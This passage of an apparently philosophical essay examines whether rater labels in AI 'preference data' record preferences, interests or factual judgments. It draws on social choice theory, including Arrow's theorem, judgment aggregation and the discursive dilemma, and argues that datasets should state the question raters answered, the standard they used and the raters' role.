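The same arithmetic does apply to how well a panel represents a larger group. If 70 per cent of users like jokes, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 78.4 per cent chance of having a majority who like them. Adding members can't make a panel less likely to reflect the majority of users, but it can make a panel less likely to be right about facts. If only 40 per cent of users like jokes, a panel of eleven is more likely than a panel of three to show, correctly, that most users don't. But if each member has only a 40 per cent chance of being right about a dose, the panel of eleven is more likely to be wrong. So a developer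 needs to know whether she is counting preferences or judgments before she decides to hire more raters.

Kazeev and Phan conclude that companies should test a model's accuracy against benchmarks and forecasting scores rather than raters' approval, because accuracy is "answerable to reality". That is good advice for questions of fact, but they present the problem as a conflict between accuracy and human preferences. A rater who marks a false vaccination figure as correct because she believes it has made a mistake, not expressed a preference for falsehood, and would probably withdraw her label if she saw the real figure. A rater who rewards a reply because it flatters her might stand by her label. Retraining would help with honest mistakes, but a rater who likes flattery might need different instructions or different work.

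### Interests and judgments

Economists who study group decisions have to make a similar distinction. Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, describes the field as combining people's welfare, interests or judgments. In a 1977 article, he had argued that one general framework could not serve all these purposes, and in particular that Arrow's framework, which uses only people's rankings, was inadequate for combining their interests.

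Suppose three flatmates are deciding whether to hold a party on Thursday. Two would mildly enjoy it, and the third has an important exam the next morning. The party wins two to one if we count rankings, but to weigh the flatmates' interests fairly we also need to know how much each would gain or lose, which the rankings don't record.

The flatmates then consider whether their balcony can hold twelve people. The exam is no reason to give the third flatmate's opinion on this more weight. If one of the others is a structural engineer, her opinion should count for more, though she has no more at stake than anyone else. An engineer in another city who won't be at the party could also give useful advice, but she has no interests for the flatmates to weigh. So combining interests requires knowing what is at stake for each person, while combining judgments of fact requires knowing how reliable each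 person is.

Raters usually have little at stake in the replies they compare; Bridget, for example, won't be eating the yoghurt. One reason to count people equally is that each of them has to live with the result, and that reason hardly applies to her. A company that wants to serve its users' interests needs to find out about those users, and it can treat Bridget's label only as evidence about what would be good for them.

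Some labels raise both issues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a company that follows the majority will train its model to miss them too. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. They note that a company could defend such a policy by arguing that those people's claims morally deserve priority, or that those people know more about the harm.

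These defences can lead a company to choose different raters. Suppose a historian who isn't Jewish recognises an obscure antisemitic trope that many Jewish raters don't know. A company that wants the most knowledgeable raters should include her. But if it reserves places on the panel to give the people at risk a say in the decision, her knowledge doesn't entitle her to one of those places, though she could advise the panel.

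Companies often combine labels the same way regardless of the raters' role. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, training one reward model on labels from many people amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. That may be a reasonable way to add up votes, but it gives a pharmacist no extra weight on a question about doses.

### Rankings written as judgments

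We might be able to use the mathematics of preference to determine whether labels are judgments. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, show that we can write any strict ranking as a set of judgments. Someone who ranks x above y and y above z accepts the statements "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z", and rejects their opposites. Transitivity then becomes a requirement of consistency, as in Broome's argument from the logic of "better than".

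Dietrich and List use this translation to give a new proof of Arrow's theorem, deriving it from a more general theorem they prove about judgments. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two, then it always follows the same person's strict preferences.

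This doesn't show that preferences are judgments. Dietrich and List acknowledge the objection that preferences are more like desires than beliefs, and offer another interpretation for anyone who accepts it. Each statement can be read as "society prefers x to y", and a person's set as the statements she desires to be true rather than those she believes. The proof works under either interpretation. So although we can write Bridget's label as "A is better than B", the notation doesn't record whether she believed this, wanted it or was applying somebody else's standard.

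Translating judgments into preferences is harder than the reverse. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, find no obvious way to do it when the judgments are about several connected statements. We could treat each complete set of judgments as an option and say that a person ranks the set she accepts above all the others, but we still wouldn't know how she ranks the sets she rejects.

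List and Pettit give an example in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract, and the same problem can arise with raters. Suppose that under a company's guidelines, a reply is harmful if and only if it recommends a treatment and the treatment is dangerous.

| | Does it recommend a treatment? | Is the treatment dangerous? | Is the reply harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
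| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater follows the guidelines, but the three majority answers together contradict them. The company will train the model to treat the reply as harmless if it collects only the final labels, but as harmful if it takes a vote on each of the reasons and then applies its guidelines. If the raters had only been saying whether they liked the reply, their answers could not have contradicted the guidelines.

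### Enjoyment, welfare and overall goodness

Although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize how AI researchers talk about preferences, they use the word in three senses themselves. *Elicited preferences* are whatever answers a developer obtains when applying an alignment technique. *Welfare preferences* are only about how outcomes affect a person's own welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* are about overall goodness, taking social and moral considerations into account.

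The difference matters when a developer combines people's answers. Suppose she surveys 100 people about a model that could write copyrighted stories, and 70 say they would enjoy it, but 60 of the 100 think that nobody should build it. If she cares only about people's immediate enjoyment, she can count their answers equally and build the model. If she wants to know what they think would be best overall, asking whether they would enjoy the model is the wrong question.

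She might also decide that a majority shouldn't settle the matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. One defence is that respecting people includes taking seriously their claims to own their work. Another is that everyone would favour the veto if they properly understood its benefits and drawbacks. Neither defence implies that copyright holders are better judges of the stories.

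An all-things-considered preference, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term, can differ from Hausman's total evaluation, although both include moral considerations. A total evaluation reflects whatever motivates the person, which may include things that she doesn't think make the outcome better. Suppose the developer lets Nadia decide whether to release the model. Nadia thinks that releasing it would be worse overall because authors would lose income, but she has run out of things to read and tells the developer to go ahead. Her total evaluation ranks release first, even though her all-things-considered preference is against it.

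Without using the word "preference", we can still ask whether Nadia would enjoy the model, whether it would be good for her, whether releasing it would be good overall, and whether she would release it if the decision were hers. She could answer yes to any of these questions and no to another.

### Stating the question and the standard

A defender of the preferentist reading could accept all this and still keep the word "preference", arguing that a broad term does no harm as long as every dataset comes with the question raters answered and the standard they used. "Preference data" would then refer only to a type of file, and readers would learn from the description what its labels record.

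This is his best reply, and it is largely right. A careful reader who learns from the description of Bridget's labels that raters marked the reply that was less risky for the user's health won't conclude that Bridget liked it more. Chalmers similarly recommends settling arguments about definitions by replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. If preference₁ is any comparative evaluation and preference₂ is a total one, Paul and Cora can agree that Bridget's label records a preference₁ between the replies but not a preference₂.

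However, naming a standard often doesn't fully specify it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI model should behave. The most popular value was truthfulness, which 49 per cent asked for. But some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some even wanted unpopular views. A dataset described only as raters' choices of the more truthful reply could combine judgments by all these standards. This is a reason to describe datasets in more detail, but not to drop the word "preference", since a dataset of "truthfulness judgments" would have the same problem.

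The description should also include the raters' role. As Coyne says, raters could play any of his three roles when answering a question like whether a reply is offensive. Two companies could ask raters the same question with the same definition of "offensive", and one might treat the answers as binding while the other replaced any that its staff disagreed with. The defender can easily add this to the description.

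The descriptions will be harder to keep useful once a developer combines the data. Suppose she trains one reward model on Bridget's judgments of risk and on records of which pictures users chose to keep. Both datasets have accurate descriptions, but the reward model gives each output a single score, and neither description shows how much of that score reflects caution and how much reflects users' taste. Coyne suggests collecting and processing labels separately for each quality, but admits that a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

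The term "human preferences" can also mislead readers who never see the descriptions. Chalmers notes that an argument about a word can matter when the word has associations that affect how people act, as "torture" does. "Human preferences" has milder associations, but these readers may think a company asked people what they wanted and gave it to them. Coyne warns that a company can appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour with its raters when it has kept nearly all the control. If the company wrote the standard, trained the raters to apply it and rejected the labels that didn't match, it could tell the public more plainly that the raters applied the company's guidelines.
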